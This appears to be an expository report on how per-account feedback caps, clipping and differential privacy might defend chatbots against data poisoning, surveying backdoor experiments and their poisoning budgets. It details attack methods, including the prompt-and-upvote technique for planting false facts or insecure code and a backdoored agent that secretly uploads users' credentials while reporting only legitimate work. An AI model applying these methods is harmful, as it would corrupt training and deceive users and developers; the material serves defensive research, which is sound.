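# Per-user caps on feedback as a defence against small-scale data poisoning

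## Training on user feedback, and what it means to cap an account

Chatbot services let users rate answers, usually with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and some companies train later versions of their models on those ratings. Anyone who can register an account can therefore add a little to the training data, including people who want to manipulate the model's behaviour. Deliberately corrupting training data is usually called data poisoning. One possible defence is to limit each account's influence, either by capping the number of ratings kept from it or by restricting how far its ratings can move the model. Both are forms of contribution bounding, and both come from privacy research that aimed to stop trained models from revealing facts about the people in their training data.

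### From a rating to a change in the model

An account here means one registered identity from which a service collects feedback, and one person may hold several. Each rating produces a feedback record, which contains a prompt, the model's response and the user's rating of that response. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) write the record as a triple (x, y, f), where x is the prompt, y is the response, and f is 1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote. The user chooses x and f but the model writes y, so an ordinary user who wants a sentence in the training set as a model answer has to get the model to produce it first.

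Companies may keep more than the rated answer. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the whole conversation around a thumbs rating for up to five years and may train on it. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* allows training on a rated conversation even when the user has otherwise opted out. Anthropic also removes the link between feedback and user ID before using the feedback, which is good for privacy but means that nobody can then count an account's records to enforce a cap. The service would have to apply the cap before removing the link, or replace the ID with a random code that still groups the account's records.

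A service can train a chatbot on user ratings in several ways. It can train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people will rate an answer, and then train the chatbot to write answers with high predicted ratings. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) trains on single up or down ratings, making each answer more or less likely according to its rating. KTO can therefore use a lone thumbs-up directly, whereas for DPO the service has to find a rejected answer to pair with it.

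*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on one kind of user rating, from collecting the ratings to testing the result on live users. The ratings were the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users of the Meta AI chatbot can leave on an answer. Users left one on about 0.1% of messages. The team assembled 1 million examples, 10% of them with a Love reaction, and trained a reward model to predict the reaction. They used its predictions as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on Love drew 28% more of these reactions than the baseline. When pushed too far, the same training produced a chatbot that signed off with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!".

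Han and colleagues call user feedback "occasionally adversarial", but they left adversarial examples in the reward model's training set and relied on a separate safety reward to keep the chatbot from drifting towards unsafe answers. That is reasonable for harmful content, but it is less clear how a safety reward would handle a false claim that looks harmless, such as a planted product recommendation.

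User ratings can change how a product behaves even without an attacker. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and the new version flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

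Other design choices reduce the influence of user ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta used predicted thumbs-ups to help select training examples, but took its main reward from trained annotators because user signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. To keep the data varied, it also capped the number of conversations from any one character at 3% of the total. The paper lists no similar cap per user.

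### Poisoned samples, backdoors and Sybil accounts

A poisoned sample is a training record that an attacker made or rated in order to change the model's behaviour. An attack's poisoning budget, M, is the number of poisoned samples it needs. Some attacks aim to change the model's answers for everybody who asks about a subject. Others implant a backdoor, a behaviour that the model shows only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally in any test that leaves out the trigger.

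Researchers usually score an attack by its attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the model shows the implanted behaviour. The details vary, even within one paper. For open questions, Hillel and colleagues report the share of answers that a second language model labelled as poisoned. For multiple-choice questions, they define success as the shift in probability towards the poisoned option. These measures aren't interchangeable, because the probability can shift before the model writes anything false in answer to an open question.

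The obvious way for an attacker to get around a per-account limit is to run many accounts, known as Sybil accounts. How well such a limit works therefore depends a great deal on what these accounts cost to create and maintain.

### One account with 300 upvotes

Capping the number of an account's records, clipping the size of its effect, and adding random noise do quite different things to the same account, though people often confuse them.

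Suppose an account has sent 300 upvotes, all for answers that recommend one brand of painkiller. For each record, the training program computes a gradient, a long list of numbers giving the direction and size of the adjustment that would fit the model to that record. Suppose each gradient has length 2, and they all point the same way because the records are near copies. If the program used all 300 in one step, the account's total push on the model would have length 600.

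A count cap keeps at most b records from each account. With b = 10, the service keeps ten of the 300 upvotes, and the push falls from 600 to 20. The cap doesn't shrink the records it keeps, so if one of the ten had a gradient of length 50, it would still count in full.

Clipping keeps the records but shrinks their effect. It scales down any gradient longer than a set size C to length C, without changing its direction. The effect depends heavily on whether the service clips each record or each account. With C = 1 and clipping by record, each of the 300 gradients shrinks from 2 to 1, so the account's gradients still have a total length of 300. Clipping by account is much stricter. The program first averages the account's 300 gradients into a single gradient of length 2 and then clips that to 1, so another 300 upvotes would gain the attacker nothing in that step.

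Adding noise means adding random numbers to the combined gradient of everyone in the batch. This makes the effect of the 300 upvotes harder to pick out, but doesn't remove or weaken any of them. If the noise has a typical size of 1 in every direction, it hides a push of length 1, but a push of length 600 still stands out. Repetition also favours the attacker. Over 100 steps, a steady push of 1 adds up to 100, while noise drawn independently at each step partly cancels out and typically reaches only about 10 in the same direction.

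*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) describes two training algorithms that perform the three operations as separate steps. The first caps the number of records per user before training starts, then clips each record's gradient and adds noise. With b = 10 and C = 1, the painkiller account's push in one step has a length of at most 10. The second algorithm draws a random group of users at each step, averages the gradients of a limited number of records from each user, clips each user's average to C, and adds noise to the sum. This limits the same account's push to a length of at most 1.

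### Sensitivity and the privacy guarantee

The figures of 10 and 1 at the end of that example are sensitivities. The sensitivity of a calculation is the most that one account can change its result, taken over every dataset and everything the account might contain. For a calculation f it is

Δ(f) = max ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖,

where D and D′ are any two datasets that differ only in one account's data. Clipping each account to C gives the sum of gradients a sensitivity of C. A cap of b together with clipping each record to C gives bC. A cap alone gives a simple count of upvotes a sensitivity of b, but it gives a sum of gradients no fixed sensitivity, because nothing limits the length of a single gradient.

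Privacy engineers care about sensitivity because it sets how much noise they must add. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard formula for noise drawn from a bell curve. For ε below 1, the standard deviation should be Δ × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε, where Δ is the sensitivity. ε and δ (epsilon and delta) state the strength of the privacy guarantee, and smaller values mean a stronger one. Suppose a service wants to publish its total number of upvotes with ε = 0.5 and δ = one in a million. With a cap of ten per account, the noise has a standard deviation of about 106, which hardly matters in a total of a million. If accounts may send up to 300, it rises to about 3,180. *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025) points out that a lower cap also forces the service to discard more data.

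The guarantee itself is differential privacy. A randomised procedure A, such as a training run with noise, satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one unit of data and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

For any outcome, such as the finished model recommending the painkiller on most test prompts, the probability with the unit's data included is at most e^ε times the probability without it, plus δ. The same holds with the two datasets swapped. When ε is 1, the factor is about 2.7, so an outcome's probability can rise from 1% to about 2.7%, plus δ. When ε is 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the inequality no longer limits how far that 1% can rise. Ponomareva and colleagues class ε values up to 1 as strong privacy protection and values up to 10 as reasonable, so a setting considered reasonable for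 privacy may guarantee very little against an attacker.

The strength of the guarantee depends on the "unit" it protects. If the unit is one record, D and D′ differ by a single upvote, and the guarantee covers the painkiller account's upvotes one at a time but is far weaker for all 300 together. User-level differential privacy makes the unit everything that one user contributed. The choice of unit matters for privacy too. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of a customer who talks to a banking assistant many times. Protecting each conversation separately may not stop the model from memorising an account number that appears in several of them. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) objects that evaluations of language models mostly protect single records, which leaves users unevenly protected when some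 contribute more than others.

The two datasets may also differ in different ways, depending on the attack. An attacker who registers a new account adds a unit of data, while one who takes over an existing account replaces a unit. Replacement can change a clipped sum by as much as 2C, because it removes the honest contribution and can add an opposite one.

Computer systems treat each account as a user. Ponomareva and colleagues concede that engineers often achieve "user-id-level" privacy in practice, since some people hold several accounts and others share one. They regard this as tolerable for privacy. Under a rule known as group privacy, someone with two accounts might see their effective ε rise from 1 to 2, which is a weaker guarantee. Few people have reason to weaken their own privacy by opening fifty accounts, but a poisoner might have good reason to open that many.

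### A privacy tool with a second use

Differential privacy was developed to protect privacy. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes it as a technology that quantifies the privacy risk to individuals whose information appears in a dataset. It can also be used against attackers, because the inequality holds whatever the reason for the difference between D and D′. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) applies guarantees of this type to image classifiers. It certifies that a prediction would stay the same under a limited number of changes to the training data combined with a small change to the test image.

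Clipping is now also used to limit what an attacker can do. In *Robust Estimation of Sparse Numerical Vectors under Local Differential Privacy*, Zhao, Yue and Zhang (2026) clip the value each user reports for this purpose. They also calculate the exact bias this causes, so that they can correct for it and clip more tightly. Their task is estimating averages, which is very different from training a chatbot.

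Differential privacy needs noise because, without randomness, an observer could sometimes tell for certain whether a person's data was used. A service worried only about poisoning doesn't need noise and might do well enough with a cap or clipping alone, but it faces an opponent who can choose how many accounts to use.

The Meta team's dataset of Love reactions had about 100,000 positive examples, so an account that supplied 300 of them would make up 0.3%. According to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), the number of poisoned samples an attack needs barely grows with the amount of clean data. If feedback training behaves the same way, having more honest users gives little protection. A cap of ten would cut the attacker's 300 upvotes to ten, but the attacker could get back to 300 by using thirty accounts. It is therefore unclear whether a per-account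 cap helps when an attack needs only a small, fixed number of samples.

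## Experiments in which a fixed number of poisoned samples is enough

In October 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The paper tested whether the success of a poisoning attack depends on the absolute number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the training data. Researchers used to describe attacks by the share they required, which implies that more data from honest users makes an attack harder. If an attack takes 0.1% of the data, for example, an attacker needs about 100 samples against a service with 100,000 records and about 10,000 against one with ten million.

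### Pretraining with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the amount this rule gives. They ran each of the eight combinations of model size and amount of text with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and three random seeds, which made 72 models.

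The backdoor made a model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. To test a model, the team gave it 300 unseen passages with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity of what it wrote, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

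The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The poisoned share was about twenty times smaller for the larger model, but this did not make that model twenty times safer.

The team tested nothing between 100 and 250 documents, so the threshold could vary within that range without being detected. The learning curves give some finer evidence. With 500 documents, the backdoor appeared in models of all sizes after they had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents.

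Model size is a possible confound. Larger models learn more from each example, so the extra clean text might weaken the attack while the extra parameters strengthen it by about the same amount. The runs on half and double the data hold the model fixed, but they cover only a fourfold range of data. Fine-tuning experiments can better separate the effect of clean data from that of model size.

### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 clean samples

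Fine-tuning, which is later training on a much smaller set of examples, is closer to what a company does with user feedback. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests when a three-word trigger followed them and to refuse them otherwise. Each poisoned sample was a harmful request with the trigger and a compliant answer. They added an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, each answered with a refusal, and mixed both into ordinary instruction data. When they kept the model the same and raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples, the attack success rate still depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned samples.

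The test was repeated on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, with an added backdoor that switched the model's answers from English to German. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples, the success rate of the language switch passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples every time. Ninety samples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. The largest dataset is about as big as the collection of "Love" reactions that Meta used to train its reward model. It was expensive to run, so most of its data points come from one training run each.

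To measure how weak the dependence on dataset size was, the team used a program that searches for simple formulas that fit the data. For Llama it found

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^M),

where n is the size of the dataset and M is the number of poisoned samples. The exponent contains 0.86^M, which shrinks quickly as M grows. To hold the success rate steady while n increases, 0.86^M has to fall in proportion to 1/log n, and so M has to rise with log log n. That is extremely slow growth. For 80% success the formula gives an M of about 30 when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. At ten million, far beyond anything the team tested, it gives 36.

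The formula summarises the experiments and shouldn't be read as a law. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas fit about as well and that small changes to the data can produce a different one. The published constants are also rounded, which matters for constants in an exponent. For GPT-3.5-turbo's language switch, the published formula predicts 80% success at 32 to 37 samples, well below the 50 to 90 the team measured.

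### Learning rate, batches and later clean training

The amount of clean data made little difference, but other features of training mattered a lot, and some of them resemble what contribution bounding does.

The learning rate sets how far the model moves in response to each gradient, and OpenAI's service lets customers adjust it with a multiplier. On a dataset of 1,000 samples, Souly and colleagues needed 20 poisoned samples for 80% success with the multiplier at 16, and 90 with the multiplier at 1. Llama showed the same pattern. Reducing each record's influence therefore makes poisoning harder, which is encouraging for clipping, but cutting the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned samples needed by a factor of only 4.5. A lower learning rate also slows learning from everyone's records, whereas clipping affects only contributions above the limit.

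A training program processes data in batches and adjusts the model once per batch, which is called a gradient step. To test whether the distribution of poison across batches matters, the team took Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers published its intermediate versions, and resumed its pretraining from the halfway point with the language-switching backdoor. They varied the overall share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share. However, when poisoned samples filled half of a batch instead of a tenth, the model had to see more of them before the attack worked. The team tentatively suggests that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, and that putting more poisoned samples in each batch spreads them over fewer steps.

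An extreme version of the experiment fits this explanation. The team trained Pythia on batches made up entirely of poison, starting from three points in its pretraining. The attack reached a high success rate after about four batches, whether the model had already seen 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches. Each batch held 1,024 samples, so the model saw roughly 4,100 poisoned samples, far more than other attacks needed, but it took only four training steps on them.

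How a service groups feedback into training batches could affect how many poisoned samples an attacker needs. If the service shuffles all its records, the attacker's samples spread out over many batches, which is about the best arrangement for the attacker. If it processes each account's records together in one step, the attacker may need more samples. Using many Sybil accounts would presumably spread the samples out again.

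Training on clean data afterwards weakened the backdoors, though not at a predictable rate. Pythia's language switch faded slowly over at least 1,700 clean steps, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. In Llama, when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 later clean samples brought the attack's success rate close to zero. Poison placed at the end worked if there were at least 100 poisoned samples and the learning rate stayed constant, but it failed when the learning rate declined during training, because by then each update barely changed the model.

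Correcting the behaviour directly was much faster. The team trained poisoned copies of GPT-3.5-turbo to answer German questions in English, and 100 such examples were enough to cut the backdoor's success below 30%. Similar training brought it almost to zero in Pythia. However, these examples targeted the exact behaviour the attacker had implanted. A company that didn't know what that behaviour was would be relying on its ordinary training data to contain similar examples. A service that keeps collecting feedback also keeps collecting poison, so it may never have a period of training on only clean data.

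### A hidden tool call takes about a thousand samples

Responding in gibberish or German is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues left open whether more complicated ones would need more samples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested a more complicated one by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as an agent that carries out software tasks by issuing commands. When the date in the model's instructions fell in 2026, the poisoned agent issued the right command and added another that uploaded the user's credentials to the attacker. Its reply to the user mentioned only the legitimate work.

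The team did 161 training runs, varying the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that threshold, even when poison made up nearly half of the data. Runs commonly reached it once they had about 1,000 poisoned examples.

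The number of poisoned samples predicted success better than their share of the data did. The backdoor was installed in 22 of the 48 runs with 25–35% poison (46%), but in only 6 of the 17 runs with 35–45% (35%). If success depended on the share, the second rate should have been higher. The evidence is still weaker than for Llama and GPT-3.5-turbo, because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold and the runs with more data also took more training steps.

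Near the threshold, chance played a large part. Four runs with the same numbers of poisoned and clean examples had attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%, although their final training losses were almost identical. A poisoning budget is therefore better understood as a range in which success becomes likely. An attacker who can't test the finished model would want to send more than the minimum, and a defender who keeps the attacker just under the threshold makes a successful attack less likely but can't rule it out.

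Clean examples helped to keep the backdoor hidden by teaching the model to behave normally when the trigger was absent. Among models that had acquired the backdoor, 31 of the 36 trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones made the malicious call on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. Of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones, only 7 had a rate that low.

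One likely reason the attack needed so many more samples than a language switch is its trigger. The clean examples also contained dates, so the model had to tell 2026 from earlier years, whereas a string of odd Latin words is hard to confuse with anything else. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It proves that a training procedure which installs a trigger through the labels of poisoned examples has in effect learned the rule that separates triggered prompts from ordinary ones. An attacker therefore needs at least as many labelled examples as it takes to learn the rule, and a rule that no efficient method can learn can't be installed this way. The behaviour itself and the demanding 90% standard may also have raised the count in *SilentCall*, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

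### Other attacks and other thresholds

Several further experiments found that a small number of poisoned samples was enough in fine-tuning. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) added a one-word trigger to harmful requests and paired each with the single word "Sure", so the training data contained no harmful answers. They tested between 5 and 250 poisoned samples in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000, on Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. With about 50 or more poisoned samples, the models nearly always began with "Sure" when a request contained the trigger, and in 60–80% of cases they went on to give a harmful answer. Dataset size made little difference.

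GPT-3.5-turbo also learned to say "Sure" after about 50 samples, but its replies ended there, and even 400 samples didn't make it give harmful answers. Whether 50 samples were enough therefore depends on whether success means saying "Sure" or giving a harmful answer. When Tan and colleagues removed every harmful request from the training data, it took about 150 samples to make "Sure" reliable, and the 1-billion-parameter Llama model then gave harmful answers only about 20% of the time.

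*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports even smaller numbers for LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that people train and share instead of retraining a whole model. The backdoor became reliable with 23 poisoned samples in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and with 15 or fewer in a 7-billion-parameter model. Larger models aren't always easier targets, though. In *ToxScreen* (2026), a backdoor that steered the sentiment of answers worked in models with 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters but collapsed at 7 and 70 billion. A backdoor that caused misclassification succeeded almost every time in the smallest models but only 2–15% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B.

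The clearest counterexample to any universal figure of 250 poisoned samples comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), in which Hu, Hu and colleagues tried to make a command-line agent download and run an attacker's script. They poisoned only the pretraining text, using documents that presented the trigger and the command as ordinary technical facts, then put the models through three further stages of clean training. Their scoring was generous to the attack, since a prompt counted as a success if the agent produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts.

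With 250 poisoned documents, the attack's success rate was zero at all three model sizes, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With 2,500 it was at most 1.4%, and with 50,000 it ranged from 0.6% to 20.8%. The attack became strong only when poison made up 0.1% of the text, which is about 500,000 documents for the largest model. At that level it succeeded on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a file path containing a company's name, but on only 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters.

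These results show that 250 documents aren't enough for every behaviour. They are weaker evidence on whether the required number grows with the dataset. In most of the low-dose runs, Hu and colleagues changed the model size along with the amount of text, and they ran each of those only once. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, success was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest, with no simple pattern. The clean stages that followed may also have removed backdoors from pretraining, as clean training did in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

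The count of poisoned samples also leaves out those that never reach training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment planted on a web page has about a 0.13% chance of surviving collection and filtering. At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to plant comments on about 190,000 pages. Similarly, if a service trains on a random tenth of its ratings, an attacker has to send about ten poisoned ratings for each one that reaches training.

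### When clean data matters

A hundred times more honest data has little effect, plausibly because none of it contains the trigger. If no honest user ever types the three Latin words, no honest record trains the model out of what the attacker taught it to do when they appear.

Theory partly supports these results. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses a one-neuron model that can be solved exactly, and calculates how strong a trigger must be when a share π of the data is poisoned. If the model can't adapt its internal features, the required strength scales as π^(−1/2), so a share a hundred times smaller requires a trigger ten times stronger. If it can adapt them, as modern networks do, the strength scales only as π^(−1/4), and the same reduction requires a trigger about three times stronger. The calculation still predicts some dilution, because a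 fixed number of poisoned samples becomes a smaller share as the dataset grows, but it explains why the dilution could be too slow to notice.

Adding clean data can even make an attack work. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, none containing any German, for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists that the unmodified model had written for other users, the trained copy gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

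Their explanation is that the model needs contrast. In the poisoned data the task and the name always occur together, so nothing shows the model that the name is what matters. Clean lists without the name supply that information. They describe the effect with a simple regression formula, in which the strength of the backdoor is

L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN)).

P is the number of poisoned samples, N is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean samples resemble the poisoned ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe the model's resistance to change, and the team chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned samples and no clean ones, L is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean samples raises it to about 0.76. With only 100 poisoned samples, L cannot exceed about 0.06, no matter how much clean data is added. The experiments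 also showed a minimum number of poisoned samples, about 500 for Qwen3-8B and a few thousand for Gemma-3-4b, a small open model from Google.

This attack is unusual, and it requires clean data that resembles the poison. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German disappeared. But a feedback dataset may well contain plenty of honest records that look like the attacker's apart from the trigger, and these could help the attack. Because the attack depends on clean data, a service can't necessarily clear a suspicious batch by training a model on that batch alone.

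In other settings, clean data does protect the model. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that mixing it in can weaken an attack if the defender has enough trusted data. Clarke and colleagues also point to a 2023 experiment by Rando and Tramèr on training from human preferences, in which poisoning less than about 5% of the comparisons failed to create a backdoor that worked regardless of the prompt. This experiment is closer to feedback training than most of the others, but its result is stated as a percentage, so it doesn't show whether a larger dataset would have required more poisoned samples.

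An attacker who only wants to make a model worse also seems to need to poison a certain fraction of the data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) models the loss of quality on ordinary text as Cε^a, where ε is the fraction of poisoned tokens and C and a depend on the model and its training. If this is right, a fixed amount of poison does less damage as the dataset grows.

A fixed number of poisoned samples may not be enough for attacks without a trigger. Someone who wants a chatbot to recommend one brand of painkiller to everybody has to compete with all the honest records about painkillers. The evidence for a fixed count comes mostly from backdoors, which don't face this competition, so we can't assume it applies to every kind of manipulation.

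### What "near-constant" means

The number of poisoned samples an attack needs barely depends on the size of the dataset. For a given backdoor, model and training method, Souly and colleagues needed only slightly more poisoned samples when they used a hundred times more clean data. The number does vary with the target behaviour, the learning rate and the stage of training, from about 15 samples to tens of thousands or more. Later training can also undo an attack that worked at first.

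For a service that caps feedback per account, this means that having more honest users won't reliably make a backdoor harder to implant, and that no single cap suits every attack. With a cap of ten records per account, an attacker needs five accounts to submit 50 poisoned samples and 100 accounts to submit 1,000. The attackers in these experiments also wrote the model's answers themselves, which a user who can only send prompts and upvotes cannot do directly.

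The table lists the budgets by behaviour. The standards of success differ from row to row, so small differences between the numbers mean little.

| Implanted behaviour | Training and amount of data | Poisoned samples | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Pretraining, 0.6–13 billion parameters, 6–260 billion tokens | 100 failed, 250 worked | Souly and colleagues |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, 1,000–100,000 samples | About 30–34 for 80% success, from the fitted formula | Souly and colleagues |
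| German answers after a trigger | Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo, 1,000–100,000 samples | 50–90 for 80% success; 20 at the highest learning rate | Souly and colleagues |
| Saying "Sure" after a trigger | Fine-tuning Llama and GPT-3.5-turbo, 1,000–10,000 samples | About 50; about 150 without harmful prompts | Tan and colleagues |
| Backdoor in a LoRA adapter | Fine-tuning, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters | 23 at 1.5 billion, 15 or fewer at 7 billion | *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* |
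| German answers learned from number lists | Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, 100,000 clean samples | About 500 | Clarke and colleagues |
| Hidden tool call that uploads credentials | Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, 795–3,181 clean samples | None worked below 750; common from about 1,000 | Pallakonda and colleagues |
| Running an attacker's script, after clean later training | Pretraining, 0.6–4 billion parameters, 15–100 billion tokens | 250 failed; 50,000 gave 0.6–20.8% success; about 500,000 gave up to 92.7% | Hu and colleagues |

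## An attack that uses only prompts and upvotes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel et al., posted July 2025, revised April 2026) tests whether someone with only an ordinary user's access can poison a model. The attacker chooses prompts and ratings but can't write the answers. The attack has no trigger because it aims to change what the model tells everyone. A few hundred ratings were enough to shift the model's choices in multiple-choice tests and to make it write insecure code, but they rarely made it state a false fact in its own words.

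### Rewarding an answer the model gives half the time

The attacker writes prompts that give the model a correct answer and a false one and have it pick one at random. The attacker upvotes the false answer when it appears and can downvote the correct one. If the attacker only asked a question and the model answered correctly, there would be no false statement to upvote.

A simplified calculation shows why the attack works best when the model is equally likely to give the false answer or the correct one. Suppose the model gives the false answer with probability p and the correct one otherwise. An upvote for the false answer pushes the model towards it in proportion to 1 − p, because the upvote changes little if the model already gives that answer nearly every time. But the attacker can upvote the false answer only when it appears, which happens in a share p of attempts, so the average push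 per attempt is proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 when p is one half, but only about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. Also downvoting the correct answer whenever it appears doubles the average push, which is still largest when p is one half.

Real models came fairly close to an even split. Hillel and colleagues got the false answer 43% of the time from GPT-5, which they used only for this test, 47% of the time from Qwen2.5-7B, and 68% of the time from Zephyr-7B, the open model they used for most of their results. At these rates, an attacker would need roughly 300 to 470 prompts to upvote 200 false answers.

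The other difficulty is that nobody else will type the attacker's odd prompt. The attacker therefore adds to the prompt the question that ordinary users would ask, so that the model associates the rewarded answer with that question and gives it when they ask.

The team tested these steps separately. According to the paper's appendix, a script built the training records by pairing prompts with prepared answers and marking the false answers as upvoted, so no ratings were collected through a live chatbot. Real records would probably be messier, since Zephyr sometimes added other text around the false statement.

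### What 200 poisoned records changed

The main experiments used KTO, the method that learns from single upvotes and downvotes, to train Zephyr on 2,000 feedback records. Of these, 10% were poisoned and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers on general subjects.

One target was the claim that an invented animal, the "wag", lives in the African jungle. When given a choice between a statement that the animal exists and one that it doesn't, the model chose the false statement 5% of the time before the attack and 65% afterwards. When the attacker left out the ordinary question, the figure was 51%. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a routine check of its abilities wouldn't have revealed the attack.

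A model that guesses at random between two options is wrong half the time, so the 51% result could mean that the model had become unsure whether wags exist rather than that it believed in them. The 65% result is better evidence that the model preferred the false claim, though not overwhelmingly.

The attack worked better with false financial news, such as a one-day fall of 9% in the S&P 500. It raised the rate at which the model chose such claims from 34% to 81%. The effect was statistically significant with 100 poisoned records, and success was still 73% when the team mixed in 10,000 clean records. This agrees with the finding in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the data, and extends it to an attack without a trigger.

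The third target was computer code. The attacker wanted the model to write programs that contact a cryptocurrency exchange without checking the server's identity, which would let a criminal intercept the connection. After training, the model chose the insecure version in 53% of multiple-choice questions and, more worryingly, wrote it in 60% of its answers to open-ended requests for code.

### False facts rarely reached open-ended answers

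For the invented animals and the fake news, the effect mostly disappeared when the model had to answer in its own words. Hillel and colleagues trained on datasets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 records with 10%, 30% or 40% poison. Even with 2,000 poisoned records out of 5,000, the model gave the answers it would have given before the attack. In a preliminary experiment with 5,000 poisoned records out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. The team expects that more poison would close the gap but hasn't tested this. Even 5,000 ratings are a lot for one person to submit.

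In another experiment, they placed the plain question and the false answer directly in the training data, which an ordinary user can't do. With 10% poison in 2,000 records, the model produced the false claim in 93% of open-ended answers, so KTO can teach a model a false fact from about 200 records. The special prompt seems to be what limits the attack. The model may be learning to pick the false statement when someone offers it two statements, as the multiple-choice test does. If so, the multiple-choice results overstate how often an ordinary user would see the false claim.

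The insecure code may have spread more easily because the model already knew how to write it. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening an existing behaviour is easier than overturning something the model knows. If so, a product recommendation might be easier to plant than an invented animal. If a chatbot already names several brands of painkiller, an attacker can upvote answers that name a particular brand without needing a special prompt, though the team didn't test a case like this.

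The attack was also much weaker with DPO, which trains on pairs of answers. With the same prompts and share of poisoned data, the team reports 11% on the multiple-choice test about the invented animals and 5% on open-ended answers. They call these effects "comparable" to those under KTO, but 11% is far below the 65% under KTO.

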